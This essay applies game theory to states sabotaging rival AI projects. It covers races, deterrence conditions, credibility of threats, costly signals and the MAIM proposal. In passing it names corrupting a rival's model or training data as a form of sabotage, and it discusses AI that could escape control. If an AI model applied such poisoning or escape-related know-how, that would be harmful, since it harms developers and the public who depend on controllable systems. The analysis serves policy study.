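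A and B could do even better by agreeing to race very slowly. Each would then have an even chance of the prize at almost no cost or risk, for an expected payoff of nearly 50.

Economists do not seem to have published a contest model in which the contestants choose both effort and sabotage and their progress endangers everyone. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) does not include sabotage, and Polborn knew of no other contest paper in which effort affects the chance of a catastrophe. The nearest match is *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, which presents a series of simple games between the United States and China. In the first game, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking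 first make matters worse. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. The illustration is partly consistent with this, since the danger increases what A and B would gain by switching from a race with sabotage to a very slow race without it, from 45 each to about 52 each.

### Where the danger comes from

The risk falls only if sabotage removes danger along with progress. Suppose instead that the danger comes from racing effort itself, whether or not the work survives. For example, an accident might happen during an experiment whose results a hacker later destroys, and a state that repeats a ruined training run also repeats its risks. Each state then spends 12.5 on racing, buys 4 units of sabotage to improve its odds, and nets −7.5, while the risk stays at 5 percent, the same as without sabotage.

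Some attacks could make a project more dangerous. Barnett and Scher list model poisoning, which means corrupting an AI model or its training data, among the ways states might sabotage one another. A poisoned model may be less capable but also harder to predict. In the illustration, sabotage reduces total effective progress from 25 units to 7.4. If it also made each remaining unit more than 3.4 times as dangerous, the risk would be higher than without sabotage, even if the states did not change their behavior.

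It also matters whether the danger depends on all the projects together or only on the most dangerous one. Polborn assumes it depends only on the most dangerous one. Each player decides how far to relax the restrictions on a risky technology, and a catastrophe strikes everyone if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. Any player who is more careful than the most reckless rival can relax its restrictions to the rival's level and improve its odds of winning without adding to the danger. So whenever the players settle on definite choices rather than randomizing, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning differently.

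In such a world, a state can reduce the danger just by attacking a rival only if its own project is safer than the rival's. Otherwise, its own project still determines the risk. If the two projects are equally dangerous, the state can make the world safer only if it also holds back its own.

### Sabotage and the leader's margin of safety

Developers can also choose how careful to be, and one with a large lead can be more cautious. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each team has a capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so caution slows a team down. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of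 0.8, a team considers its rival's success 80 percent as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on its lead, Δ. To catch a leader whose safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal, which happens at

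s = Δ ÷ e

or at complete safety if the lead is larger than e.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider sabotage, but their formula can be used to calculate its effect. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the second team reduces the leader's capability by 0.2, the lead halves and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. If the reduction is 0.4, the teams are level and disaster is certain.

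The second team has no reason to stop at either point. A small attack makes the leader less careful, which harms both teams. But if the second team destroys 0.5 of the leader's capability, it moves ahead by 0.1 and its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.125. The chance of disaster is then 87.5 percent. The attack would make the race safer only if it destroyed more than 0.8 of the leader's capability, twice the original lead.

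Sabotage by the leader has the opposite effect. If the leader destroys 0.2 of the second team's capability, the leader's advantage grows to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent, and even the victim is better off. But contestants usually have more reason to attack whoever is ahead. In Münster's tournaments, such attacks could give everyone the same chance of winning, which is the most dangerous situation in this race.

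Sabotage might also increase enmity. If an attack left the lead unchanged but raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 50 to 60 percent. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to study a gentler approach, in which every team promises part of its winnings to good causes. If the lead is still 0.4 and the teams pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they mind half as much as a rival's victory, their formula puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent instead of 50. The pledge works because the second team has less to lose if it lets the leader win.

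There is a further difficulty for states that threaten sabotage. Barnett and Scher say that such a standoff can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work. Armstrong and colleagues found that information of this kind can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 percent, and if both capabilities are public it is 42 percent. Ignorance makes a team cautious because it cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. (When enmity is lower and corner-cutting counts for more, public information can be safer than private information.)

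Models give different results for what happens when sabotage removes a contestant. Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams usually make the race safer, which they do when capabilities are public because the lead tends to be larger. In Polborn's model, contestants are most reckless when there are two of them, as long as they value the prize much less than they fear the catastrophe, because with more contestants a small relaxation of the rules is less likely to decide who wins. Going from three contestants to two could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, though going from two to one ends it in both models.

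### The "suicide region"

One might expect states to hold back if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two states are close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every intellectual task, and each has to decide whether to deploy it first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first state collects a prize worth V, and otherwise both states lose D. If the loser gets no part of the prize, then

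First state's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other state's payoff = −(1 − π)D

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that causes a loss of 500. Going first is worth 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, and coming second is worth −100. A state would therefore rather deploy, even though it expects a loss. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, the payoffs would be −130 and −200, and going first would still be better by 70. The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them.

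In this example, a state wants to go first if the prize is worth more than I/π, or 12.5. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, or 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower limit, so a worse catastrophe widens the region. Tan concludes that even a smaller AI disaster, which many people hope would serve as a warning, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

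Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where each side can retaliate, so neither strikes and a state that waits survives. Waiting is then worth about 0, while a first strike still exposes the attacker to the loss D. Because D now counts only against striking, a first strike would make sense with the same numbers only for a prize above 137.5, and this threshold rises with the harm a nuclear war would do. In the AI race, according to Tan, waiting doesn't protect a state from a rival's unsafe AI, and a state that loses to a rival with safe AI can no longer retaliate.

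All this depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy immediately and with the same risk, so a state's restraint cannot make a catastrophe less likely. In the two-state illustration, restraint does lower the chance of catastrophe, which is why the danger cuts racing effort from 25 to 12.5 when sabotage is impossible.

Restraint also reduces the danger in two other recent models, neither of which includes sabotage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of that research. If the danger is great enough, the firms cannot race forever in any equilibrium.

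*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing to make their AI safe. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In one case, the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and the states are fairly sure what it takes to build the AI. By the paper's formulas, a state in this case does best to pause alongside a rival that pauses if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It does best to pause while its rival races only if the ratio is at least about 8.9. Between those values, the two states could either both pause or both race, depending on how far they trust each other.

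Tan responds to an earlier RAND model with a similar result by arguing that it describes states deciding whether to start a race. Once the race is under way, Tan argues, a state has to assume that its rival will keep racing. This assumption is reasonable for the last few days before deployment, but less so for the years before, when states can watch and respond to each other.

Even in Tan's analysis, the shared loss does not always cancel out. If a state believes that its AI would be safer than its rival's, it gains an extra D × (π_self − π_rival) by going first. The worse the potential catastrophe, the more reason that state has to rush.

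### Deployment when rivals can sabotage

Tan's states can only deploy or wait. Suppose that each can also try to disable the other's AI just before deployment, with a probability q of success. Suppose too that attacks cost nothing and that a successful one ends the race without a winner. (This extension is an illustration, not part of the published model.) The payoffs become

First state's payoff = (1 − q) × (πV − (1 − π)D) − I

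Other state's payoff = −(1 − q) × (1 − π)D

Going first is worth (1 − q)πV − I more than waiting, so D still cancels. If attacks work half the time, going first is worth −20 and waiting is worth −50, so a state still deploys. Sabotage discourages deployment here only by making the prize harder to obtain. With these numbers, a state would prefer to wait only if attacks succeeded more than 87.5 percent of the time.

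Unreliable sabotage leaves the suicide region in place, but the region disappears if a state is certain that it can stop its rival. Waiting is then safe and worth 0, as in the nuclear standoff, while deploying is worth between −30 and −10, depending on how often the rival's attacks succeed. Unless those attacks always succeed, the shared loss now counts against deploying, and a larger loss makes deploying worse still.

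The size of the catastrophe also affects whether a state will attack. Suppose B is about to deploy and A has an even chance of stopping it. Success would spare A an expected loss of 100, so A should attack if the expected harm to itself from attacking, including the risk of starting a war, is below 50. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, that threshold would rise to 100. A worse catastrophe may therefore give the rival more reason to intervene even if it doesn't make the deploying state more careful. B would then have more reason to believe A's threat.

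A state could also use sabotage to punish deployment. Tan points out that a penalty on the deploying state alone, unlike the shared loss, does not cancel out, and proposes that developers put up a deposit that they would lose if they deployed AI without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit, twice the shared loss, is more than anyone could pay, but a smaller penalty can still stop deployment. In the example, going first is better by 70, so any certain penalty above 70 would be enough. A rival's attack could serve as the penalty without a world regulator, but it would have to come early, because a successful deployment would leave the rival unable to punish anyone.

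A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hurry. In Tan's model, an AI becomes safer the longer its developers spend on safety research, so a state that deploys early to avoid sabotage runs a greater risk of catastrophe. Even without sabotage, Tan expects a dangerous sprint near the end of the race, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unready system in self-defense. If that state could disable the rival's project, it would have an alternative, but the rival would have a reason to finish before the attack came.

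### Leaving the sabotage to others

Konrad observed that a saboteur in an ordinary contest also helps the victim's other rivals. If the victim's project endangers everyone, the saboteur helps the whole world, so each state has a reason to leave the sabotage to another.

Suppose state C has a project with 25 units of effective progress, which carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Five other states would each lose 500 in a catastrophe and have no interest in the prize. Each unit of sabotage against C costs 5 and has the same effect as before. One state acting alone would buy about 1.2 units and reduce the risk to 2.2 percent. If the five acted together, they would buy 4 units, pay 4 each, and reduce the risk to 1 percent. If they acted separately, they would buy no more in total than one state would alone, because beyond about 1.2 units, further sabotage would cost the state buying it more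 than it gained.

The state with the most to lose may end up carrying out all the sabotage. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, analyze a contest in which winning harms some members of the winning group. For example, two regions might compete for a new airport that some residents want for the jobs and others oppose because of the noise. Those opposed can sabotage their own region's bid. Baik and Lee show that if any sabotage takes place, only the person with the most to lose in each region carries it out.

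The same reasoning applies to states, although these residents attack their own side's bid and a state would attack a foreign project. In the example of state C, suppose that one of the five states would lose 500 in a catastrophe and the others would lose 400 each. After the state that would lose 500 has bought its 1.2 units, another unit would save each of the others only 4, so they buy none.

Free-riding works differently when a single operation can stop the project. Suppose that one attack costs 5 and halves C's risk, which saves each state 12.5, and that a second attack would add nothing. If only one state could attack, it would. If two could, each would prefer that the other do it. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each attacks 60 percent of the time, and there is a 16 percent chance that neither does. With ten such states, the chance that nobody attacks rises to 36 percent.

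Free-riding may matter less between great powers. Few states could disable a well-defended AI project, and in a two-sided race a state has no one else to leave the sabotage to. A rival that fears domination also has its own reason to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue.

When states disagree about the danger, the opposite problem can arise, because one alarmed government is enough to launch an attack. Suppose C's project is harmless, but each of five states has an independent 10 percent chance of concluding that it must be stopped. The chance that at least one of them attacks is 41 percent.

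## How a threat of sabotage can deter, and when it fails

In the examples so far, a state could gain from sabotage only by carrying it out. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone can be enough. They deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and compare the standoff they describe to the Cold War nuclear standoff, in which fear of the other side's weapons discouraged both sides from escalating. Whether such a threat works depends on what the rival expects to happen if it races and if it doesn't.

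### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a state is deciding whether to start a dangerous AI project, and that a rival threatens to disable it. The state gains B if the project survives and loses C if the rival disables it. If m is the chance that the rival disables the project, then

Expected payoff from racing = (1 − m)B − mC

A state that holds back gains nothing, but the rival may attack it anyway, perhaps after mistaking an ordinary data center for a dangerous one. If this happens with probability f and also costs the state C, then

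Expected payoff from holding back = −fC

Comparing the two payoffs shows that the state does better to hold back if

m > (B + fC) ÷ (B + C)

Suppose B is 3, C is 1 and, for now, the rival never attacks by mistake. The threshold is then 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent. At that level, a state that races has a one-in-four chance of gaining 3 and a three-in-four chance of losing 1, so on average it breaks even.

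The threshold depends heavily on C, the damage the attack does. If the rival can only spoil a training run and C is 0.25, it has to stop the project 92 percent of the time to deter the state. If C is 3, stopping the project half the time is enough, though a more destructive attack is also more likely to start a war. The threshold also depends on B, the state's gain from racing, which includes whatever it would lose by not racing. A state that expects its rival to keep racing has more to gain from racing itself, so it is harder to deter.

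To disable a project, the rival has to detect it in time, decide to attack, and succeed:

m = chance of detection × chance of then attacking × chance that the attack works

If each of these chances is 90 percent, m is 73 percent and the threat narrowly fails. The threat can also fail because just one of the chances is low. If the chance of detection is 70 percent, m stays below the threshold even if the rival always attacks and always succeeds.

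Detection also requires both sides to know what the rival is looking for. Barnett and Scher say that a red line should be clearly communicated and concern something the rival can monitor, such as training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill at cyberattacks. They also doubt the other two links, because governments may be too slow to develop methods of sabotage and leaders may not want to use them.

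### Mistaken attacks

Now suppose that a state that holds back still has a 20 percent chance of being attacked. The threshold rises from 75 to 80 percent, because holding back no longer buys safety. Rearranging the condition makes the reason clearer:

(m − f)C > (1 − m)B

The left side is the extra harm a state can expect if it races, and the right side is its expected gain. If the rival is just as likely to attack whether the state races or holds back, the left side is zero, and no punishment is severe enough to deter the state from racing.

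Even so, a government that cares only about deterrence may be tempted to attack on weak evidence. In the example, the threshold rises by only one percentage point for every four-point increase in mistaken attacks. If a lower standard of evidence raised m from 73 to 78 percent and f from zero to 10 percent, m would exceed the new threshold of 77.5 percent and the threat would now work. But the rival would also attack one in ten of the states that had done what it asked, and any of those attacks could start a war.

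As in the earlier example of state C, the risk of an attack on an innocent project grows with the number of rivals watching it. If three states each have an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and each would attack in response to one, the chance that the project is hit is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

Extra rivals also make it harder to race successfully. If each of three rivals has a 73 percent chance of disabling a dangerous project, and these chances are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The chances may well not be independent, since a project hidden from one intelligence service may escape them all. Three rivals are therefore a stronger deterrent than one, but they do more damage to states that comply.

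The three could avoid most of the mistakes by attacking only if at least two of them agreed, which would cut the chance of a mistaken attack to 0.7 percent. At least two would still detect a dangerous project and favor attacking it about 91 percent of the time. If the attack worked nine times in ten, m would be about 81 percent, well above the threshold.

Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, studies this trade-off for alliances that own a deterrent weapon jointly and vote on whether to retaliate. Aambø's condition for deterrence is the inequality above with f set to zero. In one case, each of four members has an 85 percent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5 percent chance after a false alarm. Aambø's formulas then give these results:

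| Votes needed out of four | Chance of retaliating after a real attack | Chance of retaliating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One | over 99.9% | 18.5% |
| Two | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| Three | 89.0% | 0.05% |
| Four | 52.2% | under 0.001% |

Aambø scores each rule by subtracting its chance of retaliating after a false alarm from its chance of retaliating after a real attack. When the members have equal votes, the best rule is usually to require two of the four votes, which Aambø calls a majority. Letting one member decide alone scores worst. Averaged over 13 sets of assumptions, the two-vote rule retaliates after 92 percent of real attacks and 12 percent of false alarms. Aambø calculates that this deters any attacker whose gain is less than about 11.5 times its loss. The calculation assumes the attacker ignores the risk of being punished even if it doesn't attack. Including that risk would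 lower the limit to 10.

The score treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which seems wrong if the false alarm leads to an attack on a nuclear power. Aambø also assumes that members make their mistakes independently, but admits that real allies share intelligence. If three governments rely on the same misread satellite image, they will all be wrong, and voting won't correct the error. The rivals of an AI project also need not belong to an alliance or wait for a vote.

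### The promise inside the threat

A state may also expect an attack because it thinks its rival wants to weaken it no matter how it behaves. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that coercion needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance.

Strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, according to the political scientist Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion*. Pauly argues that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment whether or not it complies. The book traces this through efforts to stop the nuclear programs of South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which making a threat more believable and severe also undermines the promise not to punish a target that complies.

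Sabotage of AI projects seems especially prone to this dilemma. Suppose a state plants malicious code in its rival's data centers so that it can disable them at short notice. This makes the threat more believable, but the code would work just as well against a rival that had complied, and the rival can't easily check that it has been removed. In the condition above, the code raises both m and f. Pauly's cases mostly involve a strong state pressing a weaker one, so they are an imperfect guide to a contest between equals, where each side could at least retaliate if the other broke its promise.

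### Why a threat may not be believed

In game theory, a threat is credible if carrying it out would be rational when the time came. A threat of sabotage can easily fail this test, because a state has to decide whether to carry it out once the threat has not prevented the project. An attack can still limit the danger at that point, but it also risks war.

In the earlier deployment example, an attack with an even chance of success was worth 50 to the state that made it. If the expected harm from retaliation is 70, attacking leaves the state 20 worse off than letting the rival proceed. A rival that knows this will ignore the threat.

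The state could announce a red line so publicly that backing down would leave it 30 worse off in lost reputation. Attacking would leave it only 20 worse off, so it would attack, which makes the threat credible. But if the rival crosses the line anyway, perhaps by accident, the state carries out an attack it would have preferred to avoid.

The rival may not know how the state weighs these consequences, and it can't find out just by asking. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), points out that a state has a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so its opponent learns something from a signal only if a less determined state would hesitate to send it. Mobilizing troops can meet this test because it creates a real danger of war, which means a state can make war more likely by trying to be believed.

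Fearon's main example is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia would have said much the same even if it had been bluffing. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A state may also be unable to reveal how strong it is. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but revealing the plan to Russia would have spoiled it. A state with a secret way into its rival's data centers has the same problem. If it proves that it can disable them, the rival can fix the vulnerability, and if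 it keeps quiet, the rival may not take the threat seriously.

Better information would not prevent every war, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s and made one concession after another. As it became more certain of his aims, it concluded that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted, and it went to war.

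### Why a promise of restraint may not be believed

Two states that understand each other perfectly may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. In a numerical example of Powell's model, two states share a benefit worth 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and an 80 percent chance from next year on.

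A war today is worth 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24 a year, to the rising state and 0.56 a year to the declining state. Both would do better by splitting the benefit 40 to 60 every year. But from next year, the rising state could expect 0.64 a year from a war, so it would no longer accept 0.40, and the declining state would be left with 0.36. The declining state would therefore rather fight now, even if it were offered the whole benefit in the first year, provided it cares enough about later years.

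Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the states would lose by fighting. Here the rising state's prospects improve by 0.40, and the states would lose only 0.20 by fighting. If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, it could demand 0.40 next year, and the declining state would keep 0.60, which is better than war.

Fearon stresses that the declining state in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In 1914, some German leaders were willing to risk war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but nothing would have held it to the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

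A decisive strategic advantage would be the most extreme shift of this kind, because the loser might have almost nothing left to bargain with. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

Fearon mentions two ways to remove a declining state's reason to attack now. The rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did by letting their neighbors make matching territorial gains. Or, if the declining state could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to attack now. A credible threat of sabotage has a similar effect, because the declining state doesn't have to trust its rival's intentions as long as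 it can still stop the project.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, support this idea but argue that secrecy weakens the threat. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a rival can try to deter, and not from economic growth. In their model, when the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and keeps the peace. If a state can invest in secret, it may try to finish before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, which makes mistaken attacks more likely.

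### Signals that could avert an attack

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They model the problem as a game with three steps:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send.
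2. The adversary sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c and ends the game.
3. If there was no attack, the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to exploit it. An aggressive government would gain V_D by doing so, a restrained one would gain nothing, and the adversary would lose V_B, which is more than c.

For example, if c is 20, V_D is 100 and V_B is 80, the adversary should attack when it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20 ÷ 80, or 25 percent.

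The four kinds of signal come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which sorts costs by when a state incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. If a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A state ties its hands when it will incur a cost only if it breaks its word. A reducible cost is one that the state incurs now but can recover by keeping its word.

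| Signal of restraint | When the United States pays | Could it avert an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the cost is at least V_D |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Yes, if the cost is at least V_D |

A sunk cost fails for much the same reason that the shared loss dropped out of Tan's deployment game. Suppose that the United States spends 30 on a gesture of goodwill. An aggressive government ends up with 70 if it exploits its advantage and −30 if it does not, so exploitation is still better by 100. The gesture also doesn't reveal whether the government is aggressive or restrained. A restrained government would spend up to 20 to avoid an attack that would reduce its payoff by 20. An aggressive one would spend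 up to 120, because it would also be protecting its chance of dominance, so any gesture expensive enough to discourage an aggressive government would also discourage a restrained one.

Tied hands and reducible costs instead penalize a government for breaking its promise. If the penalty is 100 or more, even an aggressive government gains nothing by breaking it. The adversary can then trust the promise even though it still can't tell which type of government it faces.

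It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise to a rival large enough. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would suffice, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might not care what other countries thought. They think an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable, is more likely to work. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But a loss that would be large today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI, which might also be able to take its property back by force.

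The most secure promise the United States could make would be to make exploitation impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. It would require AI that reliably refuses, which nobody yet knows how to build, and proof that the United States was not hiding other powerful systems.

Governments also change. If a restrained government has probability p of turning aggressive before it gains its advantage, Patell and Guest calculate that the adversary will hold off only if p is at most c ÷ V_B, which is 25 percent with the numbers above. They present this as a problem even for tied hands, but by their own payoffs a penalty of at least V_D would restrain the new government too. The limit on p matters if the penalty is smaller than V_D, or if new leaders might value dominance more than expected.

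Quek's experiments offer more support for sunk and installment costs. All four kinds of signal made a commitment more believable when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when it was low. But Quek's framework mainly concerns threats, where a sunk cost can reveal determination if only a determined state would incur it. When states are signaling restraint instead, the state that most needs watching has the most reason to incur the cost.

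Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the adversary is unsure what AI can do. Suppose the adversary sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get one first, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The overall chance is 15 percent, too low to justify an attack. If progress in AI raised each of the first two estimates to 70 percent, the overall chance would be 29 percent and the adversary would attack. But the United States could bring the overall chance back under 25 percent just by reducing the estimate that it would exploit its advantage from 60 to 50 percent. Modest steps such as appointing officials with a record of restraint or giving Congress more say over first strikes might achieve that. Some of these steps could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons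 are on the way.

The declining state can also make a rival's promises more informative. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, it responds to uncertainty with limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state then has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperation is better evidence of good intentions. This evidence is strong enough to avert a preventive war even when power is shifting a great deal. Quietly spoiling a training run might count as limited containment, but only if the victim agrees that it falls short of war.

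## Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening to disable them

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which covertly sabotaging a rival's training run is one of the milder steps. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. They wrote partly to argue against an American crash program to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Supporters compare such a program to the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the United States could not hide it and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

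### How MAIM would work

A state has reason to fear a rival's AI project whether the project escapes control or gives the rival dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such a project is fairly easy to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons. The data centers are so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it needs for the race.

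Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default. In their view, it doesn't require a treaty, only that a government considering a race for dominance recognize that its rivals have the motive and the means to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with spying. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders make a training run fail or give poor results. A state could then openly attack a data center's computers or power supply, and later strike the building itself, though they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, the state threatens targets unrelated to AI or goes to war.

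Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to take steps to keep Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) stable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear deterrence. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses, because a side that could shield itself from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Under MAIM, states would tell one another which AI projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would also agree not to fortify the data centers, since a rival that expected to lose the ability to disable a project might attack while it still could.

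Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a site complies, which would protect the owner's secrets. The most cooperative version includes joint off-switches, so that states could halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

In the deterrence condition, m is the chance that a rival disables a dangerous project, and f is the chance that it attacks a harmless one. The ban on fortification keeps m high, and inspection keeps f low. Remote sites and agreed responses would limit the damage if deterrence failed.

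Besides MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. States would therefore keep competing below the red line, and each would have to persuade its rivals that its projects stayed below it.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is both a forecast of how states will behave and advice on how they should. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), reads it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals with cyberattacks or even physical strikes. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post presenting the paper, Hendrycks writes that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, and the paper likewise describes rivals responding to a bid for dominance with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja later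 put more weight on the threat, writing that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage. The difference matters because if states regularly have to carry out the sabotage, the forecast is right but deterrence has failed.

The paper presents MAIM as today's default, but in the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, its proponents expect it to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. They also write that the United States "must make clear" that a destabilizing project will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its capacity for cyberattacks.

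Hendrycks and Khoja defend the forecast by pointing to what security agencies already do. Intelligence services need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when much less is at stake. Many American security analysts know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume that their Chinese counterparts are just as alert. In Root's simplest game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, which also supports the forecast, though this result depends on the payoffs Root chose.

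These arguments suggest that spying and preparation for an attack are likely. They give less reason to expect an actual attack, because a head of government would have to approve it and risk war.

Leaders may also not see the contest the way MAIM requires. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr observes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. An article in China-US Focus notes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence. A government has little reason to attack a rival for approaching a decisive threshold if it does not expect there to be one.

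Hendrycks and Khoja answer that attitudes will change as the stakes become clear, and that nuclear deterrence would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but MAIM would then be a forecast rather than a description of the present.

The recommendation depends heavily on the forecast that states will want to sabotage one another's projects. When critics warn that MAIM could lead to war, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates that danger with or without MAIM. They argue that rational states that do not cooperate cannot avoid escalation, and that clear threats and inspections would make an existing urge to sabotage less destabilizing. If that urge exists, MAIM replaces a worse situation, but if states would otherwise leave one another's projects alone, its threats would create a new danger.

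### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes building a dangerous AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under MAD.

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI deterrence (MAIM) |
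|---|---|---|
| What a state wants to prevent | A nuclear attack | An AI project that could escape control or bring dominance |
| When it carries out the threat | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What its rival then loses | Its cities | The project, and perhaps its data centers |
| What it needs to be able to do | Strike back after being hit | Find the project and reach it in time |
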